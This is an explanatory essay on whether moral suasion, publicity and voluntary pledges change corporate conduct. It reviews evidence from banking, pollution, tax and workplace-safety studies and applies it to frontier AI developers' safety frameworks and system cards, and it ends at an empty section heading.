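# Does moral suasion change behavior at technology firms, and when?

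## What counts as moral suasion, and what counts as a change in behavior?

Moral suasion is the attempt to change the behavior of a person or organization through appeals, publicity or requests, without a binding rule or a payment. William Lloyd Garrison and the American Anti-Slavery Society relied on it in the nineteenth century, when they tried to end slavery by arguing that it was wrong. Temperance campaigners in Britain and North America also began by urging drinkers to stop, then turned to legal prohibition after finding that persuasion had limited effect. Economists later used the term more narrowly, for the pressure that governments and central banks put on companies to hold down prices or restrict lending when no statute requires it.

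Technology companies hear moral appeals from officials, campaigners, journalists, investors and their own staff. For most of their short history, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have operated under few laws specific to AI, so outsiders who wanted them to be more careful mostly had to ask. Whether asking works depends partly on what counts as success, because appeals have produced many signed pledges but far fewer delayed or abandoned products.

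### Appeals with and without a threat

The economist J. T. Romans gave the standard economic account in a 1966 article, *Moral Suasion as an Instrument of Economic Policy*. He described moral suasion as a government's attempt to coerce private economic activity by exhortation, in directions that existing statutes do not already dictate. The word "coerce" makes sense given his distinction between two kinds of moral suasion. Pure moral suasion relies on conscience alone, while impure moral suasion carries an open or implied threat. Economists usually mean the impure kind, since governments rarely try the pure kind on an economy. Impure suasion still differs from law because nobody systematically penalizes those who refuse. For example, a bank that ignores the governor of the central bank may or may not suffer for it later.

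Romans argues that suasion works when a company expects to be worse off refusing than complying. This requires public support for the policy and a small number of targets. Britain had five major banks, so the central bank could quickly identify and censure any that refused. The United States had a great many, so the Federal Reserve had to use legal controls for the same ends.

Political scientists have had some trouble classifying moral suasion as a tool of government. In the opening chapter of *Carrots, Sticks and Sermons* (1998), which Vedung edited with Marie-Louise Bemelmans-Videc and Ray Rist, Evert Vedung objected that dividing tools into penalties and incentives leaves out pleas, and argued for three categories instead: regulation (the stick), economic means (the carrot) and information (the sermon). Olejniczak, Kupiec and Wojtowicz (2025), in *Typology of Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons*,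 found references to the book in 15 of 20 major handbooks and textbooks on public policy. They explain that the categories are ordered by how much they constrain people, since a rule limits what people may do, a subsidy leaves them free to turn it down, and a sermon is a voluntary appeal. Moral suasion belongs with the sermons, along with reasoned argument and the plain transfer of knowledge.

That last grouping is a little too broad for companies. Telling a developer privately that its model has a flaw is different from telling the developer that it ought to care. *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools* (Schneider and Ingram, 1990) separates the two by sorting policy tools into five families: authority, incentive, capacity, learning, and symbolic and hortatory tools. Capacity tools provide facts, training or money to people who would act if they could. Hortatory tools work on people's values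 and perceptions without changing the tangible payoffs. In a campaign against AIDS, explaining how the virus spreads builds capacity, while urging each person to avoid infection is hortatory.

Read strictly, this definition rules out threats, since a threat changes the payoffs. But William Gormley, whose rival scheme Schneider and Ingram discuss, counted any tool that cajoles or threatens as hortatory. The broader reading suits companies better. Almost any public criticism of a company could drive away customers or recruits, or bring regulation closer, whether or not the critic intended it, so a definition that excluded criticism with such effects would leave very little to study. The drawback of the broader reading is that when a company gives way, an outsider usually cannot tell whether its managers acted from conviction or from fear.

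The term also shouldn't be defined too broadly. A definition on the economics site VoxEU covers appeals to morality or patriotic duty, with or without a threat, but also "natural collusion" between two parties with the same interest. If a company does what it already wanted to do and a government is pleased, it is not obvious that either persuaded the other.

### The forms it takes

The least visible form of moral suasion is the private appeal. In July 1981, Canada's finance minister and the governor of the Bank of Canada asked, but did not order, the major chartered banks to limit their lending to Canadians who wanted to buy out foreign-owned businesses in Canada.

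A voluntary commitment is a public promise about future conduct that no law enforces when the company makes it. During the Great Depression, President Herbert Hoover obtained promises from employers to keep wages up as prices fell. AI developers have made such promises to governments about safety since 2023.

Mandatory disclosure combines regulation with suasion. Carrigan and Harrington (2015), in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, explain that disclosure laws require a company to gather and publish information about its operations but not to act on it. Factories in the United States, for example, must report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public inventory. The reporting requirement is a stick, in Vedung's terms, but if a factory then cuts its emissions because its neighbors have read the figures, it is responding to suasion.

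A scorecard rates companies or other bodies on the same set of indicators. Singapore's government, for example, published comparative costs for the country's hospitals to encourage them to be more efficient. Naming and shaming identifies a poor performer in public so that the exposure hurts it. The Clinton administration raised the prospect of doing this to drug companies whose prices it considered excessive. The two methods are often used together, but a scorecard also gives the top-rated company something to advertise.

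A boycott combines a moral appeal with a refusal to buy. Campaigners in the United States began one against Nestlé in 1977 over its marketing of infant formula in poor countries. Lost sales are a tangible cost, so boycotts are an impure form of moral suasion, near the edge of the definition.

Jawboning is pressure that officials put on companies outside any formal legal process. In 1962 President John F. Kennedy sharply criticized U.S. Steel for raising its prices, and the company reversed the increase.

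### AI developers and the documents they publish

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (whose research laboratory is Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Much of the argument about whether these companies respond to pressure depends on two kinds of document.

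A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Typical examples are the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. A framework usually sets a threshold for each capability, prescribes tests that show whether a model is near it, and specifies safeguards the company must have in place before going further. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework later that year, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

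A company publishes a system card, or model card, with a particular model to report that model's tests, limits and safeguards, while the framework contains the company's promises about future models. Companies write both documents themselves, and no law required either one when they began publishing them.

### Four steps of change

Suppose that outside researchers press a developer over the risk that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company might respond in any of these ways, in rising order of what the response usually costs:

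1. It changes its words. The chief executive calls the risk serious, or signs a pledge to manage it.
2. It changes what it discloses. It publishes its method of testing for the risk, and the results.
3. It changes its internal procedures or its products. It runs tests it would not otherwise have run, gives someone the authority to block a release, or builds a filter that stops dangerous answers.
4. It accepts costly restraint. It delays, limits or gives up the model, at real commercial cost, because the tests went badly.

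Safety frameworks are easy to misplace on this scale because they describe costly restraint but consist of words and disclosure. A developer's statement that it will withhold a dangerous model is a promise. It becomes restraint only when the company has a model it wants to sell, finds that the model is too dangerous under its framework, and does not sell it.

For several reasons, we shouldn't assume that a company that has taken two of the steps will probably take the rest.

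Requests differ most plainly in how much people must give up to comply. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Moral Suasion* (2016) contrasts campaigns against littering, which have done fairly well, with appeals to cut air and water pollution, which generally have not. When authorities ask people to leave their cars at home on badly polluted days, virtually nobody complies. The textbook gives no data for this generalization, and it doesn't separate two possible explanations, that driving is hard to give up and that it is already widespread. But the point about sacrifice applies fairly well to companies too. A communications department can produce a statement in an afternoon. Holding back a finished model means giving up revenue, perhaps to a rival, and requires agreement from people who did not write the statement. We would expect a company to issue a statement when asked whether or not it would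 also hold back a model, so the statement does little to show which it would do.

Pressure for openness sometimes changes a company's procedures as well as what it discloses, but a new disclosure alone doesn't show that it has. When a system card reports a test for the first time, the company may have just started running the test, or it may have run the test for years and changed only what it publishes.

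A response that requires little sacrifice can also replace one that requires more. Carrigan and Harrington observe that industries often regulate themselves to dissuade an agency from imposing stricter requirements, and Romans objected to moral suasion partly because it can delay effective legislation. If a developer publishes a framework partly to prevent legislation and succeeds, restraint that requires real sacrifice may become less likely. I would not assume this of any particular framework without evidence about why the company wrote it, but the possibility means we can't treat every pledge as a first step toward greater sacrifice.

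Companies also don't have to take the steps in order. In the mid-1990s two members of the US Congress, Sam Gejdenson and Charles Schumer, campaigned against the price of breakfast cereal. The manufacturers denied throughout that their prices were high, and then prices fell. Someone who looked only at what the manufacturers said would have judged the campaign a complete failure.

The scale also measures only conduct, not whether the conduct did any good. Hoover got agreements on wages, for example, but they did little to relieve unemployment.

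### How long, and compared with what?

A company's announcement of a change doesn't show how long the change will last. The clearest evidence that duration matters comes from a study of households. Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018), in *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, randomly divided 691 households in Japan's Kyoto prefecture into three groups. One group received messages asking them to save electricity during peak hours on certain days, a nearly pure form of moral suasion. Another faced much higher prices during the same hours, and a control group got neither. Meters recorded each household's electricity use every half hour.

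The households that received the messages cut their use by 8 percent at first, but the effect faded with repeated messages until their consumption was statistically indistinguishable from the control group's. After a break of about three months, the appeal worked again at its original strength. The households that faced higher prices cut their use by 14 percent at the lowest of the peak prices and 17 percent at the highest. Their response faded much less, and they kept saving after the higher prices ended. The participants were volunteers at home, with no shareholders or competitors, so we can't apply these percentages to companies. The concern about timing still applies, because a researcher who measured only the response to the first few messages would have found an effect that had disappeared by the end of the summer.

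The remaining difficulty is working out what a company would have done if nobody had asked. *The invisible hand of the government*, by Ongena, Popov and Van Horen, addresses this problem for banks. During the European sovereign debt crisis, the governments of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain needed buyers for their bonds, and many people suspected them of pressing their own banks to buy. The need varied sharply from month to month with the amount of old debt coming due, on dates that earlier governments had set years before. The paper compares 46 domestic banks with 14 foreign ones, in months when the government had a lot of debt to replace and in months when it had little. In the months of high need, domestic banks increased their holdings of the government's bonds by 7.1 percentage points relative to foreign banks. The effect was strongest among weaker banks and those that had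 already received government support, but state ownership made no detectable difference.

Even here, the pressure is an inference. The study has no record of a minister calling a bank, and domestic banks had their own reasons to want the bond sales to succeed, since a failed sale would have raised their borrowing costs. But the comparison does rule out many other explanations, including anything that affected all the banks in a country equally in a given month.

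Researchers studying frontier developers seldom have a comparison group like the foreign banks. There are only a handful of these companies, they follow the same news, and a public appeal to one reaches the rest. Romans thought that having few targets makes moral suasion easier to apply, but it also makes the results harder to measure. Often the only evidence is that a company changed its behavior after a request, at a time when a new law was expected, a rival had just released a model, or staff were threatening to leave, any of which might also explain the change.

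## Why would a profit-seeking company respond to moral pressure?

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) usually means giving up some profit for a social purpose when neither law nor contract requires it. *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2010) describes three possible motives. First, the company may be protecting its long-term profit, since skimping on safety raises earnings this year but may lead to lawsuits and boycotts later. Second, customers, staff or investors may accept a higher price, a lower wage or a smaller return so that the company will behave well on their behalf, which the paper calls delegated philanthropy. Third, managers and directors may spend the company's money on causes they personally favor.

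The long view and delegated philanthropy are both compatible with maximizing profit, while managers' personal philanthropy usually isn't. Outsiders have trouble telling these motives apart. A company may appoint a sustainability officer to warn it about long-run risks, or to argue for costly good deeds that its customers want. Financial results don't settle the matter either. Bénabou and Tirole read the research as showing that responsible companies earn about as much as others or slightly more, but that could be because profitable companies can better afford to be responsible.

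How moral pressure reaches a company's decision-makers matters more to a campaigner than why they respond, which the campaigner often doesn't need to know. The five main channels are customers, staff, investors, regulators, and the consciences of managers and owners.

### The five channels

One reason a profit-seeking company might respond to moral pressure is that its customers can stop buying. The best evidence here on how that works comes from paper pulp, which is a hard case for moral pressure because pulp is a commodity, producers compete on price, and profits fluctuate. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002), in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through about 70 interviews. Managers said they needed a "social license", meaning the acceptance of their neighbors and the wider public, as well as their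 legal permits. Nobody formally issues such a license, so people who want to withdraw it have to work through someone with power over the company, such as its customers or its regulator.

In the early 1990s Greenpeace organized a German boycott of paper bleached with chlorine, a process that produces the persistent poison dioxin. Among the American mills that Gunningham and colleagues studied, one sold its diapers to Europeans worried about dioxin. It cut its chlorinated discharges much further than the others, which mostly did not export. The researchers think it helped that the dioxin was in the diapers and coffee filters themselves, because buyers are harder to rouse when the harm occurs only at the factory.

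Customers' concern also has a limit. A Canadian company spent heavily on making pulp without any chlorine, expecting buyers to pay extra. They didn't, the mill lost money, and the company replaced its managing director with one who went back to short-term financial targets.

Employees who object to a company's conduct can leave or put less into their work, and job candidates can turn down its offers. Bénabou and Tirole cite research in which responsible conduct helps a company attract motivated employees. They add that a company that breaks an unwritten promise to its workers may struggle to recruit motivated people later. We expect this pressure to be strongest where a few people have skills the company can't easily replace, and weak where it can fill a vacancy in a week.

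Investors who object to a company's conduct can sell its shares, refuse to buy them, or vote against management. Tobacco, alcohol and casino stocks have earned higher returns than other stocks, according to a study that Bénabou and Tirole cite. This is consistent with some investors shunning these stocks, so that the remaining investors demand a higher return and it becomes more expensive for the companies to raise money. But investors may also discourage restraint. In the pulp industry, lenders and financial analysts discouraged very high environmental spending unless it raised productivity or the law made competitors spend as much.

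Regulators often act on what the public complains about. One Australian regulator seemed to prosecute a mill over bad smells only when enough residents had complained. In New Zealand, mills began to listen to their neighbors much more closely after a new law let individuals challenge a mill's permit, which could delay a project for years. Another mill spent $13 million on odor control that no law required. Its managers said they did it to pacify the community. Complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50 so far in the year of the interview. It is hard to tell how much the managers were trying to be good neighbors rather than protect their next permit.

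The economist Thomas Lyon argues in the magazine *Regulation* (2003) that companies take most voluntary environmental action to influence regulation, and that green consumers and cost savings explain only a little of it. As part of his evidence against cost savings, he cites a project in which an environmental group helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37 percent and save $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other companies, and none accepted.

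Companies sometimes regulate themselves to prevent a law, but they may also want the law. DuPont was the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1988, after new evidence that CFCs were depleting the ozone layer, DuPont volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later, governments tightened an international treaty to phase them out completely by 2000. DuPont had a substantial lead in developing substitutes, so it gained more than any other company when a new and profitable market replaced a low-margin commodity. Lyon thinks DuPont's promise persuaded regulators that a phase-out was affordable. Someone unaware of DuPont's commercial interest might have attributed the promise to conscience.

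Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, interviewed managers at 34 electroplating and chemical companies. Almost half gave moral reasons for complying with environmental law, but such reasons are easy to give in an interview. The companies' actions differed sharply by size and visibility. The electroplaters were mostly small firms unknown to campaigners, and with few exceptions they made environmental improvements only when regulation required them. Ninety percent considered the threat of fines and jail a powerful motivator. The large chemical companies had public reputations to protect, and they had seen how badly things could go wrong in the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Most of them went well beyond what the law required. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, based on interviews at 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers,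 likewise reports that social pressure on such firms is generally weak and that regulation remains essential.

### Who gets the pressure

Visibility matters because campaigners choose which companies to press. In *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007), David Baron and Daniel Diermeier model a campaign as a demand, with a reward if the company meets it and harm if it refuses. They call this private politics because the activist goes to the company instead of the legislature. An activist with a limited budget has reason to pick a company that it can hurt and that can afford to give in, even if another company does more damage.

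The evidence fits this fairly well. E4S's *Reimagining managerial practices* summarizes a study by Jean-Philippe Bonardi and Estefania Amer of the 350 largest British firms over ten years, which found that environmental activists targeted the most visible firms. Gunningham and colleagues compared two pulp mills in the same American state, under the same laws. The cleaner mill stood on a city waterfront, in view of downtown offices and close to several environmental groups. The dirtier one was the main employer in a remote company town, although it belonged to a larger corporation with above-average profits and could probably have afforded to do more.

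Two mills are weak evidence, but if activists pick companies they expect to yield, their success rate will overstate how well the same pressure would work on a company picked at random.

### A simple decision rule

We can put the channels together in a rule of thumb. It is only an illustration, with invented figures. Suppose that a company complies with a request when

p(C + S + G) + m ≥ k + b

Here p is the chance that others notice a refusal. C, S and G are the losses that customers, staff and government would then impose, and m is the value that the owners put on the act itself. The reasons to refuse are k, the direct cost of complying, and b, the business that the company would lose to rivals that don't comply. Investors have no separate variable because those who care only about returns will worry about the same losses as the managers, and those who care about the act itself count toward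 m.

Suppose campaigners ask a frontier developer to publish a system card, and later ask it to pause its next model for six months. All figures except p are in millions of dollars.

| Request | p | C + S + G | m | k | b | Left side | Right side | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a system card | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Pause alone for six months | 1 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 400 | 80 | 450 | No |
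| Pause for six months if rivals do too | 1 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 80 | 50 | Yes |

The developer publishes the system card even though its owners place no value on doing so. It would still publish if the chance of anyone noticing a refusal fell to 20 percent. So we can infer very little about m from a published system card.

The pause is a different matter. The threatened losses are twelve times as large as for the system card, and the owners sincerely value the pause at $20 million, but the company refuses by a wide margin. To get it to pause alone, campaigners would have to raise the threatened losses from $60 million to $430 million, about seven times as much. If its rivals pause too, it complies with no extra pressure at all. A company in this position could honestly support a joint pause while refusing to go first, and its critics could easily mistake that for hypocrisy. (They might also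 be right, since a company with no intention of pausing could use the same argument.)

The weight b deserves in practice depends on evidence about competition, but regulators are familiar with the worry behind it. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 233 American firms about their response to penalties against others in their industry. Sixty-three percent had taken some action after hearing of such cases. Most were already complying, so Thornton and colleagues concluded that the news served less as a threat than as a reminder to check their procedures and reassurance that rivals who cheated would be penalized. For DuPont, b was arguably negative, because the company stood to gain business once its rivals had to follow.

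The rule applies to each request in isolation, but a company that gives way on a small matter may attract larger demands, and might refuse a request it could easily meet for that reason. Repeated dealings can also favor restraint. A developer that pauses alone this year may make its rivals more willing to pause next year, which would benefit it even if it lost business in the meantime.

The rule also leaves out uncertainty about the danger. If managers think a model might cause a disaster that would ruin the company, a pause protects them as well as everyone else, and the left side omits this benefit. If they think the danger is remote, they will put little value on a pause however much they care about the public. Two developers with the same values could therefore respond differently to the same appeal, and persuading the reluctant one would take better evidence of the danger, not a stronger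 moral argument.

Adding C, S and G treats the channels as independent, which they aren't. Gunningham and colleagues found that legal, social and economic pressures on the mills got much of their force from one another. The Canadian province of British Columbia, for example, published a list of mills' environmental violations, and some managers feared the publicity more than the regulator. Using a single p is also too simple, because staff will often know that a company has refused something long before its customers do.

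Finally, companies can comply in ways that are visible but take little effort. Bénabou and Tirole warn that generosity in one area can draw attention away from conduct in another. Enron, for example, was a huge corporate donor before the energy company collapsed in an accounting scandal. A developer might similarly publish a system card that leaves out the tests that went badly. If outsiders can't tell the difference, the developer will avoid most of the losses that an outright refusal would have brought.

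### What an appeal does with no threat attached

In the system card example, the company responds only because of the threatened losses. Pure moral suasion would have to work through m alone, and experiments can test whether it does. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz ran a large experiment with Bulgaria's tax authority for *How to Improve Small Firms' Payroll Tax Compliance* (2024). Many Bulgarian employers report only part of a worker's salary and pay the rest in cash, which saves both sides payroll tax.

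In July 2017 the authority sent electronic letters to randomly chosen small and medium-sized firms. A control group of 10,000 received a neutral message about a website with help on filing taxes. Another 40,000 received the same message plus one of four versions of a moral appeal. The simplest version stated that paying taxes was a civic duty and that taxes financed public services for everyone. The longer versions successively added examples such as roads and schools, a statement that the services depended on the firm's own payments, and a picture of a publicly funded playground. About 18,600 firms instead received a warning that they might be audited. For most of these firms, the letter stated the chance as 1, 10, 40 or 60 percent, and the authority then audited them at those rates.

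Doerrenberg and colleagues expected the appeals to work by making the moral cost of evasion more salient. In their model, the wages that a firm hides are

E = (1 − p)(t − τ) / 2sβ

where p is the perceived chance of an audit, t is the payroll tax rate and τ is the tax rate on profits. The difference between the rates matters because a firm can't deduct hidden wages from its taxable profits. The weight that the firm gives to moral costs is β, and s measures how salient those costs are. An appeal raises s but leaves β alone. If it doubles s, hidden wages fall by half, but a firm that gives morality no weight has nothing for the appeal to work on.

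The main results cover only firms that dealt with the tax authority directly. Many others shared an email address, often their accountant's, and some accountants had received several conflicting letters. Over the next four months, firms that received a moral appeal reported a payroll tax base about 3.1 percent higher than the control group's would suggest. The increase was 5.4 percent for firms told they had a 40 percent chance of an audit and 5.1 percent for those told they had a 60 percent chance, but the differences between the audit groups were not statistically significant. Over ten months, the average effect of the moral appeals fell to 2.4 percent, while the effects of the 40 and 60 percent audit warnings were still nearly 5 percent.

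The effect of the appeals grew for about four months and then faded, much as Japanese households' response to requests to save electricity did. The effect of the simplest appeal lasted longest. Doerrenberg and colleagues suggest that firms may have gone back to their old habits once they saw that others were still cheating, which would be a milder form of the worry about rivals.

This is good evidence that an appeal can change what some firms do. Two earlier trials had found that moral appeals had very little effect on firms' payment of value-added tax, so the result may depend on the tax or the country. The appeals also probably carried some threat, since they came from an authority with the power to audit. The control letter came from the same authority, which removes the effect of merely hearing from it, but a reminder of civic duty may still sound like a warning. This is more plausible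 because another letter, which should have reassured firms, seems to have made them more careful. It told them they had a 1 percent chance of an audit, when the authority normally investigates about 6 percent of firms in a year, and they reported 2.4 percent more over the first four months.

The appeals were also fairly easy to satisfy. Firms needed to obey an existing law and pay slightly more tax, and most were small enough for one owner to decide. A large company asked to stop selling a lawful product would have to give up much more, and its managers answer to shareholders.

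### Friedman's objection

Some economists think managers should resist moral pressure on principle. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Milton Friedman (1970) argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners, who generally want to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. In his view, an executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interest requires is spending other people's money, which may come from shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices, or staff through lower wages. The executive is in effect levying a tax and deciding how to spend it, which Friedman thought only an elected government should do. He saw campaigns for corporate responsibility as attempts to achieve undemocratically what the campaigners had failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens to support.

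Friedman also doubted that executives could pursue social goals effectively. He argued that running a company well doesn't make someone an expert on inflation or poverty, and that nobody can say how much of the cost a particular company should bear. If an executive tries anyway, shareholders may fire him, and customers and staff may move to less scrupulous companies.

Friedman's objection is narrower than people often assume. He accepted that a company might improve its town to attract better workers, though he disliked hearing this described as social responsibility. He admitted that he couldn't consistently ask executives to stop this "hypocritical window dressing", since that would be asking them to exercise social responsibility. He also had no objection to a sole proprietor giving up profit, because the money is the proprietor's own. In terms of the decision rule, Friedman allows a manager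 to respond freely to C, S and G, but objects when the manager supplies m at the shareholders' expense.

A company may respond to moral pressure because its shareholders, customers or staff want it to behave well and are willing to bear the cost, which Bénabou and Tirole call delegated philanthropy. The manager is then carrying out their wishes rather than taxing anyone, a point that Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales later developed for shareholders. Friedman's answer was that these people could spend their own money on the cause. That works for a donation to an opera house, which a shareholder can make as easily as a company can, but it works much less well when the aim is to stop the company from doing harm. Bénabou and Tirole point out that if the state hasn't prohibited the harm, there is no substitute for asking the company to refrain.

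The reply seems right about harm, but it depends on what the shareholders want, and a manager may be tempted to assume that they share his values. It also leaves open Friedman's question of how much to give up. Shareholders who would give up 1 percent of their returns to avoid a serious danger might not give up half, and a manager can't work out the limit from a general appeal to the company's conscience.

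## Where the effect has been measured, does publicity improve companies' conduct?

Publicity has improved companies' conduct in several cases where researchers compared companies exposed to it with similar companies that were not. The best evidence comes from workplace safety in the United States, where news of one employer's violations seems to have made many nearby employers more careful. Voluntary pledges have a weaker record. Researchers disagree about whether the largest American pledge program on pollution achieved anything, and chemical companies that joined their industry's own program may have polluted more as a result.

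A comparison group is essential because companies that respond to pressure may have been about to change anyway. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began asking companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) cites EPA figures showing that companies that agreed cut these emissions by 59 percent between 1990 and 1996. Companies that didn't join cut theirs by 43 percent. Even the difference of 16 percentage points may not be due to the program, since a company that already plans to cut its emissions has good reason to sign a pledge to do so.

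It is even harder to tell whether shaming changed a company's conduct. Campaigners tend to pick companies at their worst, and a company that has just had an unusually bad year will usually do better the next year whether or not anyone complains. Publicity can also seem less effective than it is. If it frightens a company's rivals into improving too, a researcher who uses those rivals as the comparison group may wrongly conclude that the publicity did nothing. Ideally, some companies would escape publicity for a reason unrelated to their own intentions, but this rarely happens.

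### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

Publicity improved companies' conduct when it came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that enforces workplace safety law in much of the United States. In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who headed the agency, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

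Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared similar employers on either side of the cutoff. A factory with a fine of $41,000 probably wasn't much more dangerous than one with a fine of $39,000, but it was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to bargain their fines down to just below it. Johnson then looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometers, whose managers were most likely to have seen the story.

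The regional offices didn't follow the rule strictly, so the calculation takes two steps. Johnson estimates that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points. It also reduced the number of violations that inspectors later found at each neighboring workplace by 0.40. If crossing the cutoff mattered only because it made a press release more likely, the effect of a release is

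0.40 / 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

The average without a release was 2.3, so this is a 73 percent reduction. For comparison, research that Johnson cites found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28 to 48 percent.

The estimated 73 percent reduction has a margin of error wide enough to include a reduction of only about 20 percent. The effect also shrinks with distance, to about 30 percent when the comparison includes everything within 50 kilometers.

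Johnson's most quoted result is that OSHA would need to conduct 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The number is so large mainly because a release reaches many employers at once, so we should expect a much smaller number in an industry with few companies. A working-paper version, Johnson (2017), put the figure at 40 or more, but it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometers. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) reported that workplaces within 50 kilometers improved 75 percent as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one.

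Several checks in the working paper suggest that the press releases caused the change. Johnson tried false cutoffs at other amounts and found no effect. Before 2009, when only some regions used the $40,000 rule, neighbors' compliance improved at that amount only in those regions. Employers in other sectors didn't respond at any distance. Serious accidents also fell by 47 percent of the usual rate among the neighbors of employers fined just above the cutoff, so those neighbors probably weren't just getting better at passing inspections.

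### Who made employers care?

The releases reduced violations only where workers had some bargaining power. Johnson divided the workplaces within 10 kilometers by how common unions were in the county. A release led to 1.77 fewer violations where unions were relatively common and made no difference where they were rare. It also made no difference in states with right-to-work laws, which let employees at a unionized workplace decline to pay union dues. Johnson argues that a news story about an unsafe employer gives workers leverage only if they can already bargain. Places with strong unions may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison around the cutoff.

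The effect also depended on local newspapers. Among workplaces 5 to 50 kilometers away, a release led to 1.29 fewer violations where the main newspaper served a small area, compared with 0.42 fewer where it served a large one. Small newspapers were more likely to run the story. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) points out that the decline of unions and local news may therefore make this kind of publicity less effective.

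Some employers may also have worried about losing customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy gives the example of a flavoring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicized its violations.

Another possible explanation is that the releases reminded managers that OSHA might inspect them. Johnson tested one version of this, in which managers read the releases to learn which rules OSHA was enforcing. They should then have fixed those problems first, but violations of the rules named in a case and violations of all other rules fell by the same number. Managers may still have feared inspection in general, but that wouldn't easily explain why the effect disappeared where unions were weak, since OSHA inspects and fines employers there too.

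The evidence is weaker for the employers that OSHA named. Later inspections found 1.40 fewer violations at their workplaces, but the difference fell to 0.64 and was no longer statistically significant when Johnson excluded inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident. Campaigners who track only the company they target could therefore miss most of a campaign's effect.

Like the Bulgarian tax authority, OSHA asked companies only to obey an existing law. One of its press releases concerned a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, where the hazards included missing guardrails and flexible cords used in place of fixed wiring. Johnson's study is strong evidence that publicity can make companies obey a law the government rarely enforces.

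### Publishing every factory's emissions

OSHA publicized only the worst cases, while the Toxics Release Inventory, a mandatory disclosure scheme, covers every American factory above a certain size that uses or makes enough of a listed chemical. Reporting began in 1987, and the EPA published the first figures in June 1989. No law specifically limited most of these emissions, so the inventory comes closer than the OSHA case to a test of publicity alone.

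Investors seem to have reacted badly to the inventory. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in it lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day its data were published. Journalists were more likely to write about the companies that reported more pollution. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Reported emissions across the country fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA considered the inventory a great success.

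Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, argues that the inventory gets too much credit. Nobody tracked toxic emissions before it began, so we can't tell whether they were already falling. Bui also found that the stock market studies wrongly treated each company's loss as separate evidence. The EPA published all the figures on the same day, so any other news that day could have moved many share prices together. When Bui corrected for this, petroleum companies' losses were no longer statistically significant.

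Bui's own study covers oil refineries, which reported some of the largest reductions. Refineries became much cleaner, but largely as a by-product of ordinary regulation. Equipment that a refinery installs to meet legal limits on common air pollutants, such as sulfur dioxide, often captures toxic chemicals as well. Toxic emissions were also lower in states that had set their own goals for reducing them. Bui concludes that if the inventory did make companies clean up, it probably did so by giving state and local governments the information they needed to regulate.

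Refineries were already heavily regulated, so disclosure may have done more in other industries. In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, Cohen (2001) has no doubt that the inventory led companies to cut emissions, and cites a study in which the cuts were larger in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. But Cohen warns against assuming that other disclosure schemes will work, because we don't know why this one worked. A share price may fall after bad environmental news only because investors expect fines and cleanup costs. Several studies Cohen reviews found no loss of reputation beyond those costs.

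The data are another weakness. Factories estimate and report their own emissions, and Bui describes the records as full of errors, particularly in the first year. A company that overstated its emissions in 1987 would have suffered the worst publicity in 1989, then appeared to cut its emissions once it corrected its figures. That could explain part of the link between falling share prices and falling emissions.

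A stronger result comes from a study of drinking water. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts before and after a federal law required suppliers to send customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Larger utilities had to mail the report to each customer, and their violations fell by roughly 30 to 44 percent. These customers couldn't switch suppliers, but they could complain to local officials, and they didn't have to search a government database to learn about problems with their water.

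An experiment in China compared public and private complaints about pollution. According to the 2035 Initiative, a policy research group, the government there automatically monitors emissions at major polluting plants and posts the data online. More than a third of the monitored companies still broke pollution limits in 2019. Buntaine and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly varied whether citizens complained about violations and whether they did so privately or on social media. Public complaints to the regulator substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private ones had a smaller effect. Regulators also worked harder on a complaint when the researchers added likes and shares to it. Since the data were already public, the improvement came from people using them to put visible pressure on officials who could act.

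### Pledges to pollute less

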